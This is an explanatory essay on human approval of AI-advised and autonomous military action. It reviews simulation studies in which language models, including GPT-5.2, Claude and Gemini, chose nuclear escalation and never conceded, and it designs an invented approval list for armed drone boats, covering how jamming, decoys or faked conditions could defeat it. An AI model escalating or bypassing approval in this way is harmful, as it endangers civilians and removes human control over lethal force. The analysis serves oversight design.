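These findings come mostly from short tasks in controlled settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on AI oversight for relying either on artificial checking exercises or on purely conceptual arguments. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their exercise, so it can't show what happens to an approver's attention after three months of a campaign.

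### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, reports that most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario.

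Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side chose an action without seeing the other's. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents, after choosing other extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

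GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Still, a ministry that tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler but much larger test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in thousands of variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers in which a model chose the nuclear category ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its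 answers.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points.

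The models often gave different answers to the same question. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent of them, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A minister who sees only one of those answers could easily assume that the model would give the same answer every time. Asking the model several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers are not necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often, although in only 1.9 percent of cases.

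The language of the prompt or of the model's reasoning can also change the result. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise an invented state that could destroy a defenceless rival without risking retaliation. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese runs. In a separate test with English prompts, it launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

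### One model, very different launch rates

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to compare how the same model behaved in different tests.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses for a real state in a crisis | Less than 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against a rival over many turns | 17% of open-ended games; 100% of games with a deadline |
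| Touchent | Advise a state that expects to win and faces no retaliation | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. The tests also differed in other ways that clearly matter. Touchent made launching the winning move, presented the task as a board game and left civilians out of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues gave the model no such incentive, but left out options a real adviser might recommend, such as asking for more information or consulting allies.

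The studies show that whoever writes the question can strongly influence the answer, and an approver who sees only the recommendation won't know how the question shaped it. Their percentages don't predict how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real headquarters. Newer models have replaced many of those tested and may behave differently.

### Whether approval slows escalation

The models' choices in these simulations took effect without human approval, so the simulations can't show whether a human approver would have prevented a war. They only suggest what kind of advice an approver might receive. An adviser that never recommends a concession could narrow a leader's choices, much as American nuclear planners did during the Cold War.

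Requiring human approval slows a decision, but it may not make leaders more restrained. A leader can approve an escalation quickly, and leaders have started wars without any advice from software. A fair test would give similar groups of officials the same crisis and the same AI advice, and require a second person's approval in only some groups.

Some strategists see the delay as a disadvantage. If a state threatens nuclear retaliation, its enemy may doubt that a leader would give the order. Payne cites a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz that found nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. War on the Rocks describes how an aggressor might exploit this, for example by invading Poland and using an automated nuclear threat to keep the rest of NATO out. A government could therefore be tempted to remove the human approver because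 that person might refuse.

For ordinary strikes, the number of decisions is more of a concern than any single decision. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armed forces have always left many targets alone, partly because they lacked the staff to find and attack them all. Shereshevsky argues that AI removes this limit, so a campaign could become far more destructive even if an approver checked every strike and found it lawful. This argument is theoretical, and even without AI, people in a very bitter war might attack as many targets as they could. Still, the argument is a further reason to set a casualty threshold for a whole day or week as well as for each strike.

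### Accountability and public opinion

Naming an approver makes it easier to know whom to question after a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily make the approver more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But the prospect of blame could also make people less careful. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people follow a machine partly to share the responsibility if things go wrong.

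The West Point test doesn't help settle this, because cadets earned a small course bonus for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. A minister who could lose office over a bad strike has much stronger reasons to be careful. But that minister might refuse every risky request, including those that would save lives.

Surveys measure whether people accept the arrangement, which is a different kind of accountability. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems with different combinations of features. The officers trusted AI more when humans kept some control, when its purpose was not lethal and when there was international oversight. Officers who favoured congressional approval for AI also trusted it more. The survey measured only attitudes, and officers who trust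 a system may still use it badly.

Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to order nuclear use. Opinion can also change quickly in a crisis. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that support among Americans with military training fell by 10 percentage points during a survey taken from 9 to 23 June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Part of the drop could be due to differences between the people who answered earlier and those who answered later.

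People who are uncomfortable with one person deciding may still disagree about who else should decide. Some might want Congress to vote, while others might only want the defense secretary to confirm the order.

### A minister with minutes to decide

The error rates from the aircraft test do not apply to ministers. Horowitz and Kahn describe identifying aircraft as a job for fairly junior personnel, not for officials in the White House. The participants also worked alone, while a minister has advisers, who may correct a mistake or all repeat it.

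The participants also formed their own judgement before they saw the advice, which probably made it easier to disagree with it. A minister usually receives the recommendation first. Most importantly, the cadets' low error rate comes from rounds where they could see the answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, where participants could not check the advice against the picture. A minister reading a summary of a strike usually cannot check the advice either. Someone approving the Minab target without a recent image of the school would have had the same problem.

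The findings about explanations and repeated questions are more useful to a minister because they concern the material an approver receives. Staff can act on both before a crisis by planting errors to see whether approvers catch them, and by asking the software the same question in different words. A minister with only five minutes to decide has little time for either test.

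## Writing a reserved list that an autonomous system can follow

A minister with five minutes to decide can answer well only if the request comes for a good reason and includes the right facts. When a drone sends the request, both depend on the wording of the entry in the reserved list. An officer uses common sense to fill gaps in the list and will phone headquarters if the border on the chart looks out of date. A program applies the entry as written to whatever its sensors report, so the drafters have to settle such questions in advance.

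### What changes when a machine reads the list

A drone lacks an officer's general authority, so it needs a list of permitted tasks as well as a list of reserved ones, and it should not perform any task that is on neither list. Computer security specialists call this rule "deny by default", and most computer systems already use it to control who may open a file.

Each trigger must also be written as a test that a program can compute. For example, "near the border" becomes a distance in metres from a line on a numbered version of the chart. Drafters must also cover missing data. XACML, a standard language for writing access rules, lets a rule return "indeterminate" as well as permit, deny or "not applicable". A drone that has lost its navigation signal needs the same option, because a program that treats "position unknown" as "not over the border" could cross it. XACML also offers ways to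 resolve conflicts between rules, one of which is to let any refusal override a permit. Under that rule, a drone needs both approvals if two entries on the list apply.

The program that checks the list should be separate from the one that picks targets, so that a fault in target selection does not disable the checks. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes such a checker for rules of engagement and mission plans. A planner writes an ordinary operation order and adds rules to its paragraphs. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The checker tests each act before it happens and can allow it, deny it or refer it to a person. In a drone, the most important rules run on dedicated hardware, so they still apply without a radio link. Nobody has tested the design in practice. The paper's worked example is a search-and-rescue drone, and lethal weapons are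 left to a sequel. The paper also notes that the rules do not constrain anything their drafters left out.

### A list for patrol drones

Suppose two countries claim overlapping strips of sea. One navy patrols its side with 12 armed drone boats, run from a crewed command ship. The drones may patrol, follow and film other vessels, warn them by radio, and shoot down missiles flying towards a ship with people on board, all without approval. They need approval for the six actions in the tables. The list and its numbers are invented, although some entries are based on published rules.

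| Reserved action | Trigger | Approver | Information shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the border | A drone or its weapon would pass the claimed line nearer to home | Defence minister | Chart with both claimed lines, position error, purpose, the neighbour's forces nearby |
| First use of force | Firing at, ramming or disabling any vessel, aircraft or person that no current approval covers, except missiles heading for a crewed ship | Defence minister | Live image, the target's last 30 minutes of movement, warnings given, the two likeliest identifications |
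| Civilian deaths above the limit | More than one expected death from a strike, or more than three from all the group's strikes in 24 hours | Defence minister | The estimate and its range, what it leaves out, other weapons or times, the running total |
| Specially protected target | The target is on the no-strike list or is a hospital ship, rescue craft or other protected object | Defence minister and the ministry's chief lawyer, together | Images from two sensors, evidence that the target has lost its protection, warnings given |
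| Cyber effects outside own networks | Sending anything meant to alter or disable a system whose address is not on the navy's own list | Prime minister | The system's owner, what else depends on it, whether anyone can undo the effect |
| Changing rules or passing on authority | Any change to the list, charts, target profiles or software that widens what a drone may do, or any transfer of a permission to another system | Defence minister and the head of weapons testing, together | Old and new versions side by side, test results, the receiving system |

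| Reserved action | Time limit | Default on silence | Log | Expiry of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the border | 30 minutes | Stay on the home side or return to it | Positions, position error, chart version | One crossing or six hours |
| First use of force | 10 minutes | Hold fire, move away, keep watching | Images, movements, warnings, identification scores | 15 minutes for one target; for a mission, 12 hours or 30 minutes without contact |
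| Civilian deaths above the limit | 20 minutes | Hold fire | The estimate, its inputs, the later count of the dead | 30 minutes, or at once if more civilians appear |
| Specially protected target | 20 minutes | Do not attack | Sensor data, the lawyer's reasons | 10 minutes |
| Cyber effects outside own networks | 24 hours | Send nothing | A copy of the code, addresses, observed effects | One operation within 48 hours |
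| Changing rules or passing on authority | Seven days | Keep the old rules | Both versions and the signatures | 90 days, after which the drones may only watch |

Every log also records who answered, when, and what was on that person's screen. Only the defence minister may delegate, and only in writing to the deputy minister.

Where a border is disputed, the first entry uses the line nearer to home because the neighbour would treat crossing it as an intrusion. A minister who wants to assert the country's own claim can still approve a patrol in the disputed strip. The cyber entry depends on an address, which a program can look up, rather than on a forecast of consequences like the one in Obama's 2012 directive.

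The exemption for missiles protects crewed ships but not the drones themselves. A drone under attack must withdraw or be lost. This is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which exempts from senior review some weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. The navy will lose some drones as a result, but no drone will start a war by defending itself or another drone.

NATO's human planners follow a procedure similar to the fourth entry. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how they identify sensitive targets at the outset and send them for review at the strategic or national level. A hospital ship can lose its protection if its crew uses it to harm the enemy and ignores a warning, so the fourth entry needs a way to approve an attack. Shipwrecked people in the water belong on a separate list of forbidden targets, which no office can approve.

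The sixth entry covers only changes that widen a drone's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* has a similar rule for software that learns from an approver's past answers. The software may narrow what a system can do or require further approval, but only an authorised person can widen the system's powers. The navy would also have to freeze the drones' target-recognition software before launch. If the software kept adjusting how it identifies missile boats, it would be changing its own rules throughout the patrol.

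### Asking when the chance reaches 5 percent

Sensors rarely give a plain yes or no, so the list needs a rule for uncertain cases. In this example, a drone must request approval whenever the chance that a trigger applies is at least 5 percent.

As in *Act or Escalate?*, the threshold is the harm from an unnecessary request divided by the harm from a mistake. A 5 percent threshold means the government considers an unapproved reserved action 20 times as bad as an unnecessary request. That ratio is plausible for accidentally crossing a boundary in calm times but much too low for firing the first shot of a war. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent. A single threshold is easier to explain to crews, but a separate one for each entry on the list would fit the stakes better.

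If a drone must ask permission once there is a 5 percent chance that it has crossed a border, the rule can be applied as a distance from the line. Suppose the error in the drone's position, measured towards the line, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres. The chance of being over the line is 5 percent at 1.645 standard deviations, so the drone has to ask once its estimated position is within 33 metres of the line. If jamming raises the standard deviation to 400 metres, the distance grows to 658 metres. The drone therefore keeps further back as its navigation gets worse, without a separate rule for jamming.

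The threshold for asking should apply to the combined chance that at least one trigger applies, because several small chances can add up to a large one. If each of the six triggers has a 4 percent chance of applying, and the chances are independent, at least one applies 22 percent of the time. Small chances also add up over time. A drone that takes 100 actions a day, each with a 4 percent chance of being reserved, will take about four reserved actions a day without asking. The drone could keep a running sum of these chances and start asking about every action once the day's total passes, say, 50 percent.

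All of this assumes that the software's percentages are accurate. If testers take 59 cases that the software scored below 5 percent and find that the trigger applied in none of them, they can be 95 percent confident that it applies in fewer than 5 percent of such cases. This holds only for conditions like those in the test, not for a type of vessel that is new to the software.

Like a casualty threshold, the 5 percent rule does not settle whether an attack is lawful. Countries disagree about how sure an attacker must be. According to Sari, British policy gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed figure could work, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and the risk a mistake carries. An attack could therefore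 be unlawful even when the drone's confidence is 96 percent and the list does not require it to ask first.

### Three events on one day

At 09:10, a battery on the neighbour's coast fires a missile at the command ship, which is ten miles on the home side of the line. A drone has about 40 seconds to intercept the missile, a task on its permitted list. The checker runs all six tests almost instantly. The interceptor will stay eight miles short of the line, the second entry exempts the target, and there is no vessel where the debris should fall. The combined chance that any trigger applies is below 1 percent, so the drone fires without anyone approving the shot, under a rule the minister approved by signing the list. It reports afterwards.

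At noon the minister approves a mission in response. Until midnight the drones may attack up to four missile boats of one class on the home side of the line, and they must break off if a civilian vessel comes within 500 metres.

At 18:30, a drone finds a grey vessel inside the mission area. Its software estimates a 93 percent chance that this is a missile boat and a 7 percent chance that it is a rescue ship built on the same hull. The mission covers missile boats, but 7 percent is above the threshold for protected targets. The drone moves to get a better view, which needs no approval, but the chance that the vessel is a rescue ship falls only to 6 percent. The drone sends the request with both identifications. After eight minutes, the lawyer notices a ramp at the stern for lifting people out of the water, and the minister refuses.

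The approvers could easily have missed the ramp, especially if they trusted the 93 percent. Delay is also risky, because in most such cases the vessel would be a missile boat and might fire during the eight minutes.

The drone must also not keep taking readings until one falls below 5 percent. Readings vary from one moment to the next, so a program that checks every second will probably get one that low before long. Once a reading has reached the threshold after the drone has moved for a better view, only a person should be able to decide the question.

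Another drone is following a missile boat that an operator on the command ship has selected, and it has asked to pursue the boat across the border. At 21:00 the enemy jams both the radio link and satellite navigation. No answer arrives, so the drone stays on the home side, and it moves back to 658 metres from the line because its position error has grown. It may finish the attack on the selected boat if it has kept that boat in view throughout, but it may not choose a new one. Senator Schiff's bill has the same rule. The drone may still shoot down missiles heading for a crewed ship.

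After 30 minutes without contact, the mission approval lapses and the drone sails to a meeting point. The minister may have agreed to a ceasefire in the meantime and cannot tell the drone. *Law at the Speed of AI* treats a lost link similarly, with authority ending at limits set before launch and a cancellation taking effect when the link returns.

An enemy who learns the rule can clear the strip of drones by jamming them for half an hour. Predelegating attacks on new targets would remove the incentive to jam, but it would leave the choice of targets to software when nobody could correct it. Keeping a crewed ship within sight of the drones, with a laser link that is hard to jam, would cost more but would avoid both problems in most weather.

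A navy would need many more tests than these three. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has published scenarios that could supply them. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) lists stress-testing rules of engagement among its purposes. It contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, and the institute deliberately gives no answers. A ministry that used them should have its lawyers and commanders write down the right response to each scenario before running the software.

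### How many requests people can answer

If the group sends 600 requests an hour, a single approver would have six seconds for each. If each request takes two minutes to consider, the work comes to 1,200 minutes, which would keep 20 approvers busy for the full hour. Twenty would be enough only if the requests arrived evenly and nobody took a break. With 25, each person would be busy 80 percent of the time, and someone could start on most requests immediately.

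A cautious threshold could easily produce six hundred requests an hour in busy waters, since that is only one from each of the 12 drones every 72 seconds. Nineteen in 20 of the requests that only just reach 5 percent turn out to be unnecessary, and an approver who sees hundreds of these will start approving by habit.

Other people also cannot stand in for those on the list. A defence minister who sets aside an hour a day can consider 30 requests at two minutes each. The drones would send 600 requests an hour, or 14,400 a day, so the minister would see about one in 480. A ministry could hire 25 officials to answer the rest, but those officials would then hold the power that the list reserves to the minister.

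Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want a person to evaluate and approve every target designation and engagement, and they accept that this will cause some delay. They would give software more latitude in sorting and classifying sensor data. Their model could work for a patrol that meets four hostile boats in a night, but at 600 requests an hour, people would sign approvals without exercising judgement on each one.

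Merging duplicates would reduce the number of requests to the minister, since 12 drones that see the same boat should send only one. A better camera also reduces the number of doubtful cases. *Law at the Speed of AI* would limit the rate of requests by narrowing what the system may do or adding a second approver when too many arrive. For armed drones, narrowing is the safer choice. If an enemy sent out 200 decoy boats to overwhelm the minister, the drones would have to pull back. If the threshold were raised instead so that fewer cases needed approval, the same decoys could cause the drones to fire without it.

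### Approving one shot or a whole mission

Approving the mission at noon replaced up to four requests with one, which the minister could spend an hour considering. The disadvantage is that the minister never saw the boats. Lawyers disagree about how much a commander can settle in advance this way.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) requires anyone who activates an autonomous weapon to make sure that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. That is realistic only with tight limits like those the ICRC has proposed for a treaty. The paper also holds that advance instructions are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers must do everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

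Sari objects that nobody can finish the assessment at activation. The law requires attackers to verify the particular vessel they are about to hit, and no vessel has been chosen when the drone sets out. Sari describes three ways to carry out the remaining assessments once there is a target. People can make them from the drone's sensor data, which slows the attack. The machine can make them, although current AI is poor at weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Or the machine can break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes the weapon less useful. The 500-metre rule in the invented mission is an example of the third.

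The two views lead to similar limits for the drafter. A mission approval should state the type of target, the area, the end time, the maximum number of attacks and when to break off. Without the maximum, the minister's approval at noon could cover attacks on 40 boats by midnight. The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. Under that rule, a mission approval could cover missile boats but not fishing boats that the enemy has fitted out to lay mines, because a drone could mistake ordinary fishing boats for them. A person would have to approve each attack on the minelaying boats.

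These limits are not yet treaty law. In August 2026 the ICRC urged the expert group in Geneva to include the restriction in its draft. The June draft called for human judgement and control but did not require constant direct control. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that governments at the November review conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not agree that it would be binding.

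In the worked list, the first shot needs its own approval because it can start a war. Each attack that may hit a protected target or exceed the casualty limit also needs its own approval. Once fighting has begun, a mission approval can reasonably cover attacks on warships in open water.

### Translating "hostile intent"

A captain may fire in self-defence at a vessel that shows hostile intent. A program can detect only signs of intent, such as a fire-control radar locking on, an uncovered gun turning towards a ship, or a boat that keeps closing at 30 knots after two warnings.

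An enemy who learns a checklist like this will avoid the listed signs, and innocent people sometimes show them, as when a frightened fisherman speeds up to get home. The worked list therefore uses the signs only as a reason to send a request. If an enemy avoids them all, the drone holds fire and may be lost. If the fisherman shows two of them, a minister gets an unnecessary request, but neither mistake kills a civilian. Annett and Giordano likewise argue that present systems cannot accurately interpret intent, so a person must be able to step in at every level.

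*Law at the Speed of AI* also suggests keeping the vague standard in plain language next to the exact rule and having a second program judge each act against the standard. If an act passes the exact rule but seems to violate the standard, a person decides. This could catch some cases the drafters missed. The second program should not be able to approve anything by itself, since it may misread the standard too.

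The captain of a crewed ship should keep the ordinary right to act on hostile intent. The case for a stricter rule on the drones is that nobody is aboard them.

### Small actions that add up

When twelve drones each move half a mile closer to the line within an hour, they look like preparation for an attack, even though none has crossed it and one drone making the same move would be on patrol. The remedy is to keep a running total, as already suggested for casualty thresholds, but for the whole group.

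The third entry does this for deaths. Three strikes with an expected 0.9 deaths each bring the total to 2.7. A fourth would bring it to 3.6, so it needs the minister's approval. A navy could keep similar counts of shots fired, vessels turned back and drones within five miles of the line. It should use a weekly total as well as a daily one, because otherwise a planner can schedule the next strike for just after the 24 hours end.

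A shared count fails when the drones cannot communicate. If each of the 12 applied the full limit of three deaths, the group could reach 36. Each drone therefore needs its own share of the limit before it sails, which here is a quarter of an expected death. In practice, a drone that has lost contact could attack only where there are almost certainly no civilians.

According to the ICRC, the law of war lets attackers judge the military advantage of several strikes together only if the strikes belong to one attack with defined limits, such as a raid on the radars of a single air-defence system. This rule prevents a commander from using the benefits of a whole campaign to justify one bad strike. It does not cap the number of lawful strikes, so any limit on the running total has to come from policy.

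Counters detect only what someone thought to count, but an officer who reads the whole log each day might notice that the drones have in effect closed a fishing port, even if no entry mentions ports.

### Proving that an approval is genuine

A digital signature is much better evidence of a minister's approval than a voice on the radio, which software can now imitate. The minister's device uses a secret key to sign a message that contains the request number, the exact action, the target and the expiry time. The drone checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them, so an enemy who captures a drone can't use its key to forge approvals.

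Because the signature covers the request number, nobody can reuse an earlier approval for a new target. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the checker should carry out exactly the act the person approved. If the target turns around after the minister signs, the drone needs a new approval. The paper also provides for actions that need two officers, each of whom holds part of a credential. A thief with the minister's phone would also need the lawyer's part to approve an attack on a protected target.

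The navy also needs a way to cancel stolen keys and to replace the signature method if someone breaks it. Drones at sea can receive a cancellation only when they are in contact, which is another reason for short expiry times. As with the nuclear codes, a valid signature shows only that someone used the right key, not that the minister read the request or was free to refuse it.

### How much of the list to keep secret

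An enemy who knew the list could plan around it, for example by finishing an attack within the ten minutes a minister has to answer. But citizens and legislators need to see who holds which powers. The government should publish the six actions and the approving offices, and share the thresholds, time limits and target profiles only with the forces and the legislators who oversee them.

Secrecy will not last, though. Enemies will capture drones, and they can learn a threshold by sailing boats a little closer each day and watching the response. Loading each drone with only the numbers for its own patrol, and changing them often, limits the damage. Drafters of a reserved list should aim for what designers of codes have long sought under Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle, a system that stays secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The default to hold fire meets this standard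 fairly well, because an enemy who knows about it can push the drones back but can't make them shoot. A predelegation does worse, because an enemy who knows its conditions can fake them and provoke an attack.

### When the approver orders something unlawful

The separate list of forbidden targets is the best protection the software can offer. If a minister signs an order to fire on people in the water, the drone refuses, and the log goes to an inspector outside the ministry. This works only for acts that are unlawful in nearly every case and that sensors can recognise. Deciding whether 12 deaths are excessive for a given target takes judgement, and a program that overruled the minister would be making a decision that the reserved list is meant to keep away from machines.

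Enemies can also exploit absolute prohibitions. If the drones could never fire on a ship marked with a red cross, an enemy could protect its missile boats by painting red crosses on them. Hospital ships are therefore on the reserved list rather than the forbidden list, so that a minister and a lawyer can look at the evidence.

A determined leader could get around the forbidden list more simply by changing it. The sixth entry requires two officials to sign any change, but a prime minister who can dismiss them both can replace them with others who will sign. To guard against this, a government could have the system send every proposed widening of the rules to a parliamentary committee and wait 72 hours before loading it. That delay may be too long in wartime, but a leader with bad intentions would use any emergency exception to avoid it.

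Soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out an atrocity. Replacing them with drone boats removes that check at the scene of the shooting, but the officer who sends the boats out can still provide some of it at the dock. That officer should see the current list of forbidden targets, with any recent deletions marked, and should have the right to keep the boats in port.
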